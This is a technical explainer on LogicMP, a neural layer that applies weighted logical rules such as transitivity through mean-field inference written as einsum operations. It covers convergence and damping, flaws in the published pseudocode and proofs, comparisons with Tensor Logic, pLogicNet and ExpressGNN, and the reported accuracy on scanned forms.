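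With a weight of 0.1, every marginal drops from 0.5 to about 3 in a million. At the next step, the premises are very unlikely to be true, so the rule has almost no effect and every marginal returns to 0.5. With a weight of 0.01, the marginals avoid this cycle and settle near 0.20. A network would not assign 0.5 to everything on a real form, but the calculation shows that a seemingly small weight can be too high for simultaneous updates.

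### Damping and guarantees of convergence

The usual remedy is damping, which moves each marginal only part of the way to its new value. If η (eta) is the step size, the next marginal is (1 − η) times the old one plus η times the newly computed one. *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields* (Baqué, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2015) notes that people had used damping for years without a formal justification, sometimes mentioning it only in the published code. Damping often works, but the user has to find a suitable η by trial and error.

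For some models, inference converges without damping. *Parameter Learning and Convergent Inference for Dense Random Fields* (Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2013) presents an inference algorithm for fully connected random fields that is guaranteed to converge. According to Baqué and colleagues, the guarantee requires the model to have only single-variable and pairwise terms, and the pairwise terms to be concave. The guarantee therefore does not cover transitivity, which links three atoms at a time.

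Baqué and colleagues found a method with a guarantee that does not depend on the form of the terms. They damp the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves:

new log-score = (1 − η) · old log-score + η · computed log-score

This update is equivalent to minimising an approximation of the original objective plus a penalty equal to d times the KL divergence between the new and old marginals, with η = 1/(1 + d). The penalty keeps each step small enough for the approximation to remain valid. The method provably converges whenever d is greater than L, a bound on how fast the gradient of the expected score can change as the marginals change. For pairwise models, L is the largest eigenvalue of a fixed matrix. Models with larger terms each need their own derivation of a bound.

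In the three-atom example, L is at most twice the rule weight, or 40 at a weight of 20, so the guarantee requires steps smaller than 1/41. In practice, steps of one half end the oscillation with either kind of damping, and the updates settle at (0.88, 0.88, 1.00). Damping finds the best product, but it doesn't reduce the overconfidence about z, which comes from the product form and not from the search.

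On long documents, too, the guarantee requires much smaller steps than necessary. For transitivity on 512 tokens, a crude bound on L is about 2,000 times the weight. At a weight of 0.1, the guarantee requires steps of about 1/200, but steps of 1/4 are small enough to bring the undecided form to a stable value of about 0.03. A layer with only five iterations could not make much progress in steps of 1/200.

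In experiments by Baqué and colleagues, damping mattered for models with strong repulsive terms, which favour different values. On 21 grid-shaped models of this kind, undamped simultaneous updates failed. After one second, their KL score (with a constant left out, lower is better) was about −2,400, compared with about −18,300 for ordinary damping and −18,600 for one-at-a-time updates. On 100 image segmentation problems, which mostly involve attractive terms that favour equal values, undamped updates did about as well as the other methods.

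Their closest parallel to a logical rule is a system that uses six cameras to locate football players. Its model has repulsive terms that link more than two variables. The table gives the detection accuracy (higher is better) after different amounts of computing time.

| Method | 0.5 s | 1.3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no damping | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| One at a time | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
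| Simultaneous, damped probabilities | 0.308 | 0.781 | 0.829 |
| Simultaneous, damped log-scores | 0.626 | 0.802 | 0.829 |

Without damping, the system detected almost no people. One-at-a-time updates stopped improving at 0.656. Baqué and colleagues attribute this to the updates being greedy, which also made their order matter at a weight of 20. Both kinds of damping reached the same accuracy, but damping the log-scores reached it faster.

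The transitivity rule contains both attractive and repulsive links. Each premise attracts the conclusion, so raising the probability of C(a,b) raises that of C(a,c). The two premises repel each other when the conclusion is improbable, so we have no general reason to expect undamped updates to be safe for this rule.

### Five steps in practice

Xu and colleagues report no such trouble. They varied the number of iterations on three datasets: Kinship (inferring people's gender from family relations), UW-CSE (inferring who advises whom in a university computer science department) and Cora (finding duplicate entries in a bibliography). Performance improved over the first few iterations and then stayed level. They attribute this to mean-field inference typically converging within several steps, and they use five. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that results on images usually improve little after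 about five iterations.

This is good evidence that oscillation did not ruin the results on these datasets, but it does not show that the marginals were accurate. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the system ranks the atoms by probability. If every marginal were far too extreme but in the right order, the score would be the same. The rule weights on these datasets were all 1, so the test also does not cover stronger rules.

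Training may help the updates settle, because a network that has learned to predict z correctly leaves less for the layer to correct. If the logit of z in the three-atom example were 3 instead of −1, undamped simultaneous updates at a weight of 20 would settle on (0.88, 0.88, 1.00) within two steps. The updates are therefore most likely to oscillate when the network's scores disagree with a strong rule, which is also when a user most needs the layer to work.

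Average performance over a dataset can hide a few inputs of this kind. A simple check is to run one extra iteration on each input and compare the marginals before and after it. In the cycle at a weight of 20, the marginals of x and y would change from 0 to 0.88 between the fifth and sixth steps.

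## From a logical rule to tensor operations

A mean-field update adjusts each atom's score once for every grounding that contains the atom. Xu and colleagues call each adjustment a grounding message. For transitivity on a 512-token form, a single iteration involves about 400 million messages. LogicMP (Logical Message Passing) replaces the loop over groundings with three matrix multiplications. It first reduces the computation needed for each message, then sums all messages of the same kind in one operation.

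### One product per grounding

The general formula for a message averages over every combination of values that the other atoms in the grounding could take. If the grounding has L atoms with D possible values each, there are D^(L−1) combinations. Transitivity has three binary atoms, so there are four combinations. The table lists them for the date example, where both premises have a probability of 0.9.

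| C(February, 25) | C(25, 1998) | Probability | Grounding holds if C(February, 1998) is false? | Grounding holds if it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 0.09 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | 0.09 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | 0.81 | no | yes |

The grounding holds with probability 0.19 if C(February, 1998) is false and with probability 1 if it is true. The first three rows contribute 0.19 to both probabilities. Softmax depends only on the difference between two scores, so these rows cancel and only the last one matters. The message in favour of "true" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times the rule weight.

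Theorem 3.1 of Xu and colleagues extends this to every clause. A clause is false only when all its parts are false, so an atom can affect the outcome only if all the other parts are false, which is the same as the premise of the implication being true. The message is the probability of that combination, and it favours the value that makes the atom's own part true. One product of L−1 numbers replaces a sum over D^(L−1) combinations. This reduces the computation only slightly for transitivity, but the longest rules in their experiments have six atoms, and if each atom is true or false, the other five have 32 combinations.

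### One tensor operation per implication

All groundings of an implication have the same form, so their messages are products of entries from the same tables of marginals. Let Q be the matrix whose entry Q(a,b) is the current probability of C(a,b). The total message to C(a,c) from the first implication is the sum of Q(a,b) · Q(b,c) over all tokens b.

Einstein summation, or einsum, is a notation for sums of this kind. In "ab,bc->ac", the letters before the arrow label the rows and columns of the two inputs, and the letters after it label the output. The computer multiplies matching entries and sums over any letter missing from the output, here b. This particular einsum is ordinary matrix multiplication. Transitivity needs three:

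| Implication | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| C(a,b) ∧ C(b,c) ⇒ C(a,c) | einsum("ab,bc->ac", Q, Q) | raises C(a,c) |
| C(a,b) ∧ ¬C(a,c) ⇒ ¬C(b,c) | einsum("ab,ac->bc", Q, 1−Q) | lowers C(b,c) |
| C(b,c) ∧ ¬C(a,c) ⇒ ¬C(a,b) | einsum("bc,ac->ab", Q, 1−Q) | lowers C(a,b) |

A clause has one implication for each of its atoms. The full algorithm is short:

1. Apply softmax to the network's scores to get the first marginals.
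2. Compute one einsum for each implication from the current marginals.
3. Multiply the results by the rule weights and add them to the network's original scores, with a minus sign for implications that conclude "not".
4. Apply softmax to get new marginals, and return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

Xu and colleagues published software that reads a rule as a line of text, converts it to clauses and builds the layer, so the user does not have to write the einsums. The example rule in its instructions is C(i,j) ∧ C(i,k) ⇒ C(j,k), which is equivalent to transitivity only if C(i,j) always equals C(j,i).

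### How the cost falls

For a rule with M variables over N objects, the original calculation takes on the order of N^M · L² · D^(L−1) operations. There are N^M groundings with L messages each, and every message needs up to L multiplications for each of the D^(L−1) combinations. Theorem 3.1 removes the factor D^(L−1). The einsums then reduce N^M to N^M′, where M′ is the largest number of variables that any single step must handle together.

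For transitivity, M′ and M are both 3. Each einsum performs 134 million multiplications, as many as a loop over the groundings would. It is faster because the multiplications are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. It also saves memory because the program stores matrices of 262,144 numbers instead of listing the groundings.

Longer rules can also need fewer multiplications. Xu and colleagues give the example of a chain:

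r₁(a,b) ∧ r₂(b,c) ∧ r₃(c,d) ⇒ r₄(a,d)

Summing over b and c together takes N⁴ steps because the sum must be computed over every combination of a, b, c and d. Multiplying the first two matrices takes N³ steps and gives a table over a and c. Multiplying this table by the third matrix takes another N³ steps. For 512 objects, this reduces the number of steps from 69 billion to 268 million.

No fast method is known for finding the best order of multiplication in general, but a standard library finds it within milliseconds for rules with at most six variables. If one predicate contains all the variables of a rule, as in R(a,b,c,d), choosing a better order saves no computation, because at least one step has to handle all the variables.

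### More than two labels

Many networks choose one label from a list, such as the topic of a research paper. For these networks, Xu and colleagues let an atom state that the label belongs to a given set, because a separate true-or-false atom for each topic would allow a paper to have several topics or none. They extend Theorem 3.1 to clauses made of these set-membership atoms.

As an example, consider the rule that if paper x is about reinforcement learning and cites paper y, then y is about reinforcement learning too. Suppose x has this topic with probability 0.7 and certainly cites y. The rule adds 0.7 times its weight to y's reinforcement learning score and does not change y's other scores. If y has the topic with probability 0.2, the rule also adds 0.8 times its weight to every score of x except the one for reinforcement learning. A softmax over all topics then turns each paper's scores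 into probabilities.

Theorem 3.1 saves more computation here. With 20 labels and three such atoms in a clause, it replaces a sum over 400 combinations with one product.

### One pass over the date

The date has three tokens, so Q is a 3 × 3 matrix. Suppose the network is certain that each token shares a block with itself and gives both directions of a pair the same score:

| | February | 25 | 1998 |
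|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1998 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first einsum multiplies this matrix by itself. For "February" and "1998", it gives 1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.61. The table shows the results of all three einsums for a rule weight of 1.

| Pair | Original logit | As conclusion | As first premise | As second premise | New logit | New probability |
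|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, 25 | 2.20 | +2.16 | −0.64 | −0.14 | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| 25, 1998 | 2.20 | +2.16 | −0.14 | −0.64 | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| February, 1998 | −0.40 | +1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

After one pass the answers are still yes, yes and no, but the third probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.46. After five passes the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.85, so the three tokens correctly form one block.

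### Groundings that repeat an atom

These probabilities are too high. Only 0.81 of the 1.61 in the first einsum comes from the grounding that links "February" to "1998" through "25". The other two terms come from setting b equal to "February" or to "1998". In the first case the grounding is

C(February, February) ∧ C(February, 1998) ⇒ C(February, 1998)

This is true whatever the answers are, so it should have no effect on any atom. But the einsum treats the two appearances of C(February, 1998) as separate atoms, and so uses the pair's current probability as evidence for the pair. The other two einsums do the same with the probability that the two tokens are in different blocks. If the network is certain that each token shares a block with itself, the net effect is to add 2w(2q − 1) to the logit of a pair with probability q, where w is the rule weight. This pushes probabilities away from one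 half.

The effect is large in the date example. Here are the results with and without these groundings, along with the exact marginals of the joint model:

| Calculation | February, 25 | 25, 1998 | February, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| All groundings, one pass | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| All groundings, five passes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Without the always-true groundings, one pass | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
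| Without the always-true groundings, five passes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Exact marginals | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Mean-field inference is accurate here if it leaves out the always-true groundings. Including them makes all three answers overconfident, in addition to any overconfidence from the mean-field approximation itself.

The derivation by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem because their formula defines a message using only the atoms in the grounding other than the one being updated. The translation to einsum introduces the problem by assuming that all atoms in a grounding are different. Neither the pseudocode in their paper nor the code in their repository's instructions excludes the repeats. For pairs of different tokens, one can fix this by setting the diagonal of Q to zero before the multiplications while keeping the original diagonal in 1−Q.

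Always-true groundings make up 15 of the 27 groundings for three tokens, but only 0.4% for 512 tokens. They can still affect results on long forms, because each pair still has two of them, which can move its logit by up to twice the rule weight in either direction. A network trained with the layer could learn scores that partly compensate. It is unclear how much these groundings affected the published results, because Xu and colleagues could not release all their code for document images, citing privacy issues at Ant Group, where most of them worked.

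Other rules have the same weakness. The rule that friends of smokers smoke, S(a) ∧ F(a,b) ⇒ S(b), is always true when a and b are the same person. In one of the rules for the university dataset, a and b are both authors of a publication t, so the premise contains the same authorship atom twice when a and b are the same person. If that atom's probability is 0.5, the einsum uses 0.25 instead of 0.5.

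### An error in the printed code

The pseudocode in the paper contains a separate mistake. It computes all three messages for transitivity correctly, but then adds them up as

msg_to_ac + msg_to_bc + msg_to_ac

The printed line includes the message to the conclusion twice and omits the message to the first premise. The repository version adds each of the three messages once, so the printed line is probably a typo.

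A layer copied from the printed version would assign too high a probability to joining tokens. In the date example, without the always-true groundings, one pass would raise the probability for "February" and "1998" to about 0.75 instead of 0.56. The result would also depend on the order of the pair, with 0.95 for "February" and "25" but 0.92 for "25" and "February".

### Rules made of several clauses

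Some rules are equivalent to several clauses joined by "and". Theorem 3.2 states that the message of such a rule is the sum of the messages of its clauses, so LogicMP can treat each clause as a separate rule with the same weight.

This fails for the simple rule "A and B". The rule is false if A is false, and holds with probability Q(B), the probability that B is true, if A is true. The correct message to A is therefore Q(B). Splitting the rule into clauses gives "A" and "B". The clause "A" has no premise and sends A a message of 1, while the clause "B" does not contain A and sends it no message. With Q(B) at 0.5 and a weight of 2, the correct update raises A's logit by 1, but the split version raises it by 2.

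The error in the proof is the assumption that the premise of each clause fixes the values of all the other atoms in the rule. That is true if every clause contains every atom, but the clause "A" does not contain B. More generally, the theorem holds whenever no combination of values can make two clauses fail at once. "Anna smokes if and only if she has cancer" meets this condition, because one clause fails only if she smokes without having cancer and the other only if she has cancer without smoking. In "A and B", both clauses fail when A and B are both false.

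Splitting the rule into two clauses gives a valid but different Markov logic network. With a weight of 2 and no other evidence, the exact probability of A is 0.81 for the single rule and 0.88 for the two clauses. The difference disappears for hard constraints because both versions allow the same worlds. Transitivity is a single clause, so the error does not affect the form reader.

### "There is some"

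Xu and colleagues claim that LogicMP can convert any first-order rule whose only quantifier is "for all". This does not cover Richardson and Domingos's example rule that friendless people smoke. Written as a clause, the rule requires that each person either smokes or has some friend, and "some" is an existential quantifier.

For a fixed list of people, "some friend" means that person 1 is a friend, or person 2 is, and so on. The rule then becomes an ordinary clause with one friendship atom for each person on the list, and Theorem 3.1 still applies. If Anna has three possible friends, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the message to "Anna smokes" is the probability that she has no friends, which is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50.

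But this is a product over all people, and an einsum can only sum over them, so the layer would need another operation, such as adding the factors' logarithms and exponentiating the sum. *Embedding Tarskian Semantics in Vector Spaces* (2017) likewise adds special tensors and a nonlinear operation to evaluate existential quantifiers.

Without this quantifier, some ordinary facts are hard to express. The rules that Xu and colleagues list for the university dataset include this clause:

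¬student(x) ∨ advisedBy(x,y) ∨ tempAdvisedBy(x,y)

The clause has "for all" in front of both variables, so it means that every student has every person y as an adviser or a temporary adviser. The natural rule would be that every student has at least one. A finite weight allows exceptions, but the clause still raises the probability of every possible adviser for each student.

### Tensor Logic

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, makes a broader claim about einsum. He proposes a programming language based on the observation that logical rules and Einstein summation are essentially the same operation. The logical rules he means are those of Datalog, a simple language in which a rule derives new facts from known ones. For example, x is an aunt of z if x is a sister of some y who is a parent of z:

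Aunt(x,z) ← Sister(x,y), Parent(y,z)

If each relation is a matrix of zeros and ones, multiplying the Sister matrix by the Parent matrix counts the people y who connect x to z. A step function then turns every positive count into 1, which gives the exact Aunt matrix.

In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) tested this on family relations in the Bible. They started with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent-child links, and applied the rule that an ancestor of someone's parent is also that person's ancestor. Their einsum, "xy,yz->xz", has the same pattern as the first one in LogicMP. After 74 iterations, the program had found 33,945 ancestor links. These included all the parent links, another iteration would have added nothing, and nobody was their own ancestor.

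Datalog rules and mean-field inference share an einsum but differ in several ways. A Datalog rule only goes from its premises to its conclusion, and it can add facts but never withdraw them. Suppose a form has two blocks of ten tokens, and the network wrongly links one token in the first block to one in the second. If a Datalog program applied transitivity and symmetry to the network's predictions, it would merge the two blocks completely. LogicMP also sends messages back to the premises. If the network is confident about all the other pairs, each of the other 18 tokens provides a grounding that counts against the wrong link in the first iteration, and no grounding supports it.

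The step function also means that in Datalog, one connecting person is enough to establish that x is an aunt of z, and a second changes nothing. In LogicMP, each token b that links a to c adds to the score of C(a,c), so five links count five times as much as one.

In exchange, Datalog is more predictable. Its conclusions always follow from the facts and rules, and because facts only accumulate, the calculation must eventually stop, whereas mean-field updates give approximate probabilities and can oscillate. The step function, however, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives a neural network no useful training signal. Domingos allows a sigmoid in its place, with a temperature that controls how closely it resembles a step. Shah and Zadrozny tested only Datalog-style reasoning and left full first-order logic and probabilistic reasoning as open problems.

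Einsum can also express exact probabilistic inference. Domingos shows that computing a marginal consists of multiplying tensors and summing over their indices. However, each index there stands for the possible values of one atom, so a form with 512 tokens would need 262,144 indices. Because the mean-field approximation replaces the joint distribution with one probability per atom, LogicMP can use indices that stand for tokens instead, and transitivity needs only three.

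## Training a network with the rules in place

LogicMP is a layer that adjusts a network's scores. Xu and colleagues train the network in two ways. On forms, they train it end to end, treating the layer as part of the model and comparing the layer's output with the correct answers. On relational graphs, they use distillation, which trains the network to imitate the layer's output. The choice of method affects whether a user can later change or remove a rule.

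### End-to-end training

The form reader learns from 149 annotated forms. The annotated blocks of each form become a grid of correct yes-or-no answers, one for every pair of tokens. The network scores the pairs, and the layer runs its mean-field updates on the scores. The program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, summed over all pairs. Finally, the program backpropagates this loss through the updates to the rule weight and the network's parameters.

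A label for one pair also trains the scores of other pairs. In the three-atom example, x and y have logits of 2, z has a logit of −1, and the rule is x ∧ y ⇒ z. At a rule weight of 2, a small increase in x's score raises z's logit by about 0.18 times as much after one pass. If z is labeled true, training raises the network's scores for x and y as well as for z.

The table shows how the loss in this example responds to the rule weight when the weight is zero. A negative number means that a higher weight would reduce the loss, so training raises the weight.

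| Correct answers for x, y, z | Do they obey the rule? | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | yes | −0.41 |
| yes, no, no | yes | −0.28 |
| no, no, no | yes | −0.93 |
| yes, yes, no | no | +0.36 |

The correct answers on a form always obey transitivity, which suggests that training will usually give the rule a positive weight. But the gradient that raises the weight shrinks as the network improves. If the network already gives z a logit of 3 and all three answers are yes, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is only −0.03. A weight that is too high can also increase the loss by making the updates overconfident or causing them to oscillate, and training then lowers the weight.

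If the rule's weight falls to zero, the layer returns the network's own probabilities, and the rule has no effect even though it is still in the code. The loss does not prevent this, because cross-entropy favours correct answers and has no separate term for obeying the rule. The published pseudocode also shows no lower limit on the weight, and a negative weight would make the layer favour violations.

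Xu and colleagues do not report the learned value of the weight. It would be hard to interpret on its own because the same weight has a stronger effect on a longer form. Comparing the predictions with and without the layer is a more direct check.

### Distillation

Distillation needs a target that respects the rules but stays close to what the network already predicts. Posterior regularisation defines such a target. Let p(v) be the network's distribution over worlds, with independent atoms, and let φ(v) be the total weight of the groundings that are true in world v. The target is the distribution h that minimises

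KL(h‖p) − λ · E_h[φ(v)]

The KL divergence penalises departures from the network. The second term rewards satisfied groundings, and λ sets the balance between the two. Writing out both terms as one sum gives

Σ_v h(v) log( h(v) / (p(v) · exp(λφ(v))) )

Dividing p(v) · exp(λφ(v)) by its sum over all worlds, C, gives a probability distribution h*. The expression equals KL(h‖h*) − log C. Since C does not depend on h, the minimum is at h = h*, so h* is the target. With λ = 1, h* is the joint distribution that LogicMP already approximates, with the network's scores as unary potentials.

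The layer runs five updates to estimate the marginals of h*. The network then learns to match them by reducing the squared difference between its logits and the layer's. The program treats the layer's logits as fixed targets, so no gradient passes through the layer. Because the rules supply the targets, this method can train the network on unlabeled atoms.

All rule weights stay at 1 in these experiments, so each grounding of the strict rule that nobody is both male and female counts as much as a grounding of the loose rule that the teacher of a graduate course advises its teaching assistants. The university rule that wrongly makes every person an adviser of every student also has weight 1.

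### How repeated distillation strengthens a rule

Each distillation target starts from the network's current scores, which already reflect earlier targets. A rule is therefore applied again in every round, and a weight of 1 does not limit how strongly the network follows it. The table shows this for the three-atom example, assuming the network matches a one-step target perfectly in each round and has no other training signal.

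| Rounds | Network's probability for x and y | Network's probability for z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

A layer with a weight of 1 would give z a probability of 0.42 on the original scores. After ten rounds of distillation, the network gives it 0.96. The length of training has determined the strength of the soft rule, which is now almost a hard constraint.

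Real training takes small steps, and known facts fix the values of some atoms, so the drift may be slower. The drift would do little harm on Kinship, where the rules have no exceptions, but it could cause overconfidence under the looser university rules. The published scores measure only ranking, so they would not reveal any overconfidence.

### Earlier methods based on expectation-maximisation

Two earlier systems, pLogicNet and ExpressGNN, also trained neural networks using Markov logic. Their joint distributions contain only the rules and the known facts, and the network learns to approximate the probabilities of the unknown facts. LogicMP instead includes the network's scores in the joint distribution.

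Both systems use variational expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the rule weights fixed and trains the network to approximate the distribution over unknown facts. The M-step holds the network fixed and adjusts the rule weights. Together the steps maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the known facts:

E_Q[log P(known, unknown)] − E_Q[log Q(unknown)]

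Q is the product of the network's marginals, as in mean-field inference. The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of Q. Entropy is highest when every probability is 0.5, so this term discourages unnecessary certainty.

*Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (Qu and Tang, 2019) introduced pLogicNet for knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Newton, born in, UK". Its network represents every entity and relation as a vector and uses these vectors to score possible facts. In the E-step, pLogicNet uses the rules to estimate the probability of each unknown fact from related facts, sampling from the network any related facts that are also unknown. Facts with a high enough probability under the rules become positive training examples for the network, and the rest become negative ones.

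The M-step would require computing Z, because Z changes with the weights. pLogicNet avoids this by using pseudo-likelihood, which scores each fact given the facts that share a grounding with it. For each fact, the gradient for a rule's weight is the fact's target value minus the probability that the rules give it. The target is 1 for a known fact and the network's own prediction for an unknown one. For example, the rule that people live where they were born holds for Newton but not for Einstein. If it is a known fact that Newton lived where he was born, and the rules give that fact a probability below 1, the weight goes up. If the network gives the same conclusion about Einstein a lower probability than the rules do, the weight goes down.

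Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the table of vectors with ExpressGNN, in which a graph neural network computes each entity's vector from that entity's neighbours in the knowledge graph. Such a network can give identical vectors to entities that the rules would distinguish, so ExpressGNN adds a separate trainable vector for each entity. It trains on random batches of groundings because there are too many to process at once.

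Zhang and colleagues keep every rule weight at 1 when they test inference alone. When they also learn the weights, they start them at 1 and use an M-step like pLogicNet's. On one large knowledge graph with the full training data, learning the weights raised the ranking score from 0.45 to 0.49.

### One mean-field step and the E-step

Xu and colleagues use ExpressGNN as the network below LogicMP on graphs. They state as a proposition that distillation with one mean-field step has the same learning objective as ExpressGNN's E-step. In the proof, they differentiate the expected weight of satisfied groundings with respect to one atom's probability and get the sum of the messages that LogicMP sends to that atom.

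Distillation and ExpressGNN's E-step share the part of the gradient that comes from the rules, but ExpressGNN's objective also has an entropy term, which the proof leaves out. The derivative of the entropy with respect to an atom's probability is minus the atom's logit, so the full derivative is the total message minus the logit. The E-step therefore stops when each logit equals its message, whereas distillation keeps raising or lowering a score while the message is nonzero. With only the rule x ∧ y ⇒ z at weight 1 and no known facts, the E-step settles at 0.45 for x and y and 0.55 for z. Distillation from the earlier starting scores keeps pushing z towards 1.

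With several steps, a target can include indirect consequences of a rule. Suppose the rule is transitivity and the network links only adjacent tokens on a line. The first step supports links between tokens two places apart, and the second can support links up to four places apart. Xu and colleagues report that using several steps improves performance, which they attribute to a more precise gradient.

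### Why most atoms are unknown

The graph experiments with ExpressGNN and LogicMP both use the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the database may be true or false. Each missing fact therefore becomes another variable to infer. Under the closed-world assumption, every missing fact would be treated as false.

This greatly increases the number of variables. A single relation between pairs of 300 entities has 90,000 ground atoms. The artificial intelligence part of the university dataset has 300 entities and 731 known facts, but about 95,000 ground atoms and 73 million groundings. Only about 4,000 of the atoms are queries the system has to answer. Under the closed-world assumption, the rest would have fixed values.

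The extra variables matter because records are often incomplete. If two people co-wrote a paper but the database lists only one of them, the closed-world assumption makes the premise of a rule about co-authors false. Under the open-world assumption, the missing authorship has a probability, and the rule still has an effect in proportion to that probability.

pLogicNet limits the problem by choosing which unknown facts to consider. One of its knowledge graphs has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, which allow about 300 billion possible facts. Qu and Tang include an unknown fact in training only if some rule derives it directly from known facts. In the first round, the rules labelled 64,929 of these facts as true, with a precision of 79%.

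### Relational Neural Machines

*Relational Neural Machines* (2020) presents a model that combines neural scores and weighted rules in one distribution, as LogicMP does. The goal is to train the network and the rule weights together. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) explains that Relational Neural Machines make predictions by searching for the most probable world instead of computing marginals.

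The gradient for a rule's weight is the number of true groundings in the training data minus the expected number under the model. The expectation involves the partition function Z, so Marra and colleagues, in their 2020 study of inference methods, approximate Z by a product of separate terms, one for each rule and one for the network. The network's gradient then does not include the rules, only the difference between the labels and the network's predictions.

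This may explain why Xu and colleagues describe the training in that work as separate, even though the paper describes it as joint. The rules can still affect the network if some labels are missing, because an EM procedure uses the rules to fill in the missing labels and then trains the network on the results. In the digit experiment with 60% misleading links, adding EM to the inference method raised accuracy from 89% to 96%.

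### What remains in the network

On forms and text, the scored predictions come from the layer, so the reported improvements reflect the network and the rules together. On graphs, Xu and colleagues do not state clearly whether they score the layer's output or the output of the network trained to imitate it. Only scoring the network by itself would test how well it had learned the rules.

Other results show that a network may learn little from the rules during training. On a dataset derived from the dictionary WordNet, pLogicNet's default network alone ranked the correct answer first in 1.5% of tests. Combining it with the rules at prediction time raised this to 39.8%. That network represents a relation as a fixed displacement between two vectors, which cannot capture a symmetric relation unless the displacement is zero. A more flexible network scored 43.0% alone and 43.5% with the rules.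 Xu and colleagues also report that, with an earlier distillation method on text, the distilled network alone scored slightly below an ordinary one and did better only when the rules were applied to its output.

With end-to-end training, a user can change the rule or its weight without retraining the network, but the network may have adapted to the original rule. Because the loss is computed only from the layer's output, the network's raw scores may be inaccurate without the layer.

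A user can't turn off a distilled rule by setting a weight to zero, because the rule's effects are spread across the network's parameters. Removing the rule means retraining the network, for instance from a copy saved before distillation. This is true even if the layer is kept after distillation, since removing the layer later wouldn't remove what the network has absorbed. An organisation that expects its rules to change therefore has a reason to keep them in a layer instead of distilling them, even if distillation would make the final system simpler to run.

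### Neural Markov logic without written rules

The more recent Neural Markov Logic Networks take the opposite approach and learn from data what the rules would otherwise specify. They keep the exponential formula of Markov logic but replace the count of true groundings with neural networks that score a whole world. Training raises the scores of worlds in the data and lowers the scores of worlds the model generates.

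Earlier neural Markov logic networks scored small fragments of a world. A network that scores fragments of k objects can express the same distributions as Markov logic rules with up to k variables and no quantifiers or named objects. *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (Jung, Marra and Kuželka, 2026) uses a graph neural network to score the whole world at once. Its sampler runs several random walks in parallel, each on a version of the distribution with a different amount of noise. The walks regularly exchange worlds, so those with more noise help the others escape from isolated regions.

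Jung and colleagues use the model to generate molecules. They check whether the molecules are valid after sampling, rather than enforcing the rules of chemical bonding during it. The model can learn to make invalid molecules improbable, but it contains no explicit bonding rule. MC-SAT therefore can't be used, because it needs written clauses, and users have no rule to inspect or edit.

*Neural Markov Prolog* (Thomson and Page, 2024) keeps written logic but uses it to design the network. For example, a programmer can state who is friends with whom, and the program connects the corresponding neurons. Although these statements have infinite weight, they determine the network's structure and do not guarantee that its predictions obey a rule such as transitivity.

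## Measured accuracy and speed on images, graphs and text

Xu and colleagues tested LogicMP on scanned forms, relational graphs and news text. On forms and text, the network learns from labelled examples, and the rules correct its output. On graphs, the network has no labelled examples of the relation it must predict, so it learns about that relation mostly from the rules.

### Scanned forms

The forms come from FUNSD, a public collection of noisy scans with 149 training pages and 50 test pages. The task is to group each page's tokens into blocks and label each block as question, answer, header or other. The measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted blocks that are correct) and recall (the share of true blocks that the system finds). Xu and colleagues ran each experiment eight times and averaged the scores. Every method in the table uses LayoutLM as its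 network.

| Method | F1, all blocks | F1, blocks of more than 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tag each token in reading order (BIOES) | 80.1 | 33.7 |
| Score stretches of text (SpanNER) | 74.0 | 22.0 |
| Link tokens in a graph (SPADE) | 80.1 | 43.5 |
| Score every pair of tokens | 82.0 | 46.7 |
| Pairs with a relaxed semantic loss | 82.0 | 47.8 |
| Pairs with LogicMP | 83.3 | 50.1 |
| Pairs with both | 83.4 | 50.3 |

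Adding transitivity through LogicMP raises F1 by 1.3 points on all blocks and by 3.4 points on long ones. Predicting pairs instead of tagging each token makes a bigger difference, raising F1 by 1.9 points on all blocks and by 13.0 points on long ones without any rule.

Long blocks benefit most because they contain many pairs, and some of their tokens are far apart. A block of 20 tokens has 190 pairs. If the network got each pair right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 190 right in only 15% of such blocks, compared with 97% of three-token blocks, which have three pairs. Transitivity lets the easier predictions for neighbouring tokens correct those for distant tokens.

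Xu and colleagues do not describe how they turn the final grid of pair predictions into blocks. This matters because a very simple procedure, such as joining all tokens linked by a chain of positive predictions, also produces consistent blocks. If the plain network's score already includes such a step, the gain comes from LogicMP's better use of the evidence. If not, a simpler procedure might achieve part of the gain. Averaging the network's two scores for each pair, one in each direction, would be another simple comparison. Extra capacity cannot explain the improvement, since the layer adds only one parameter.

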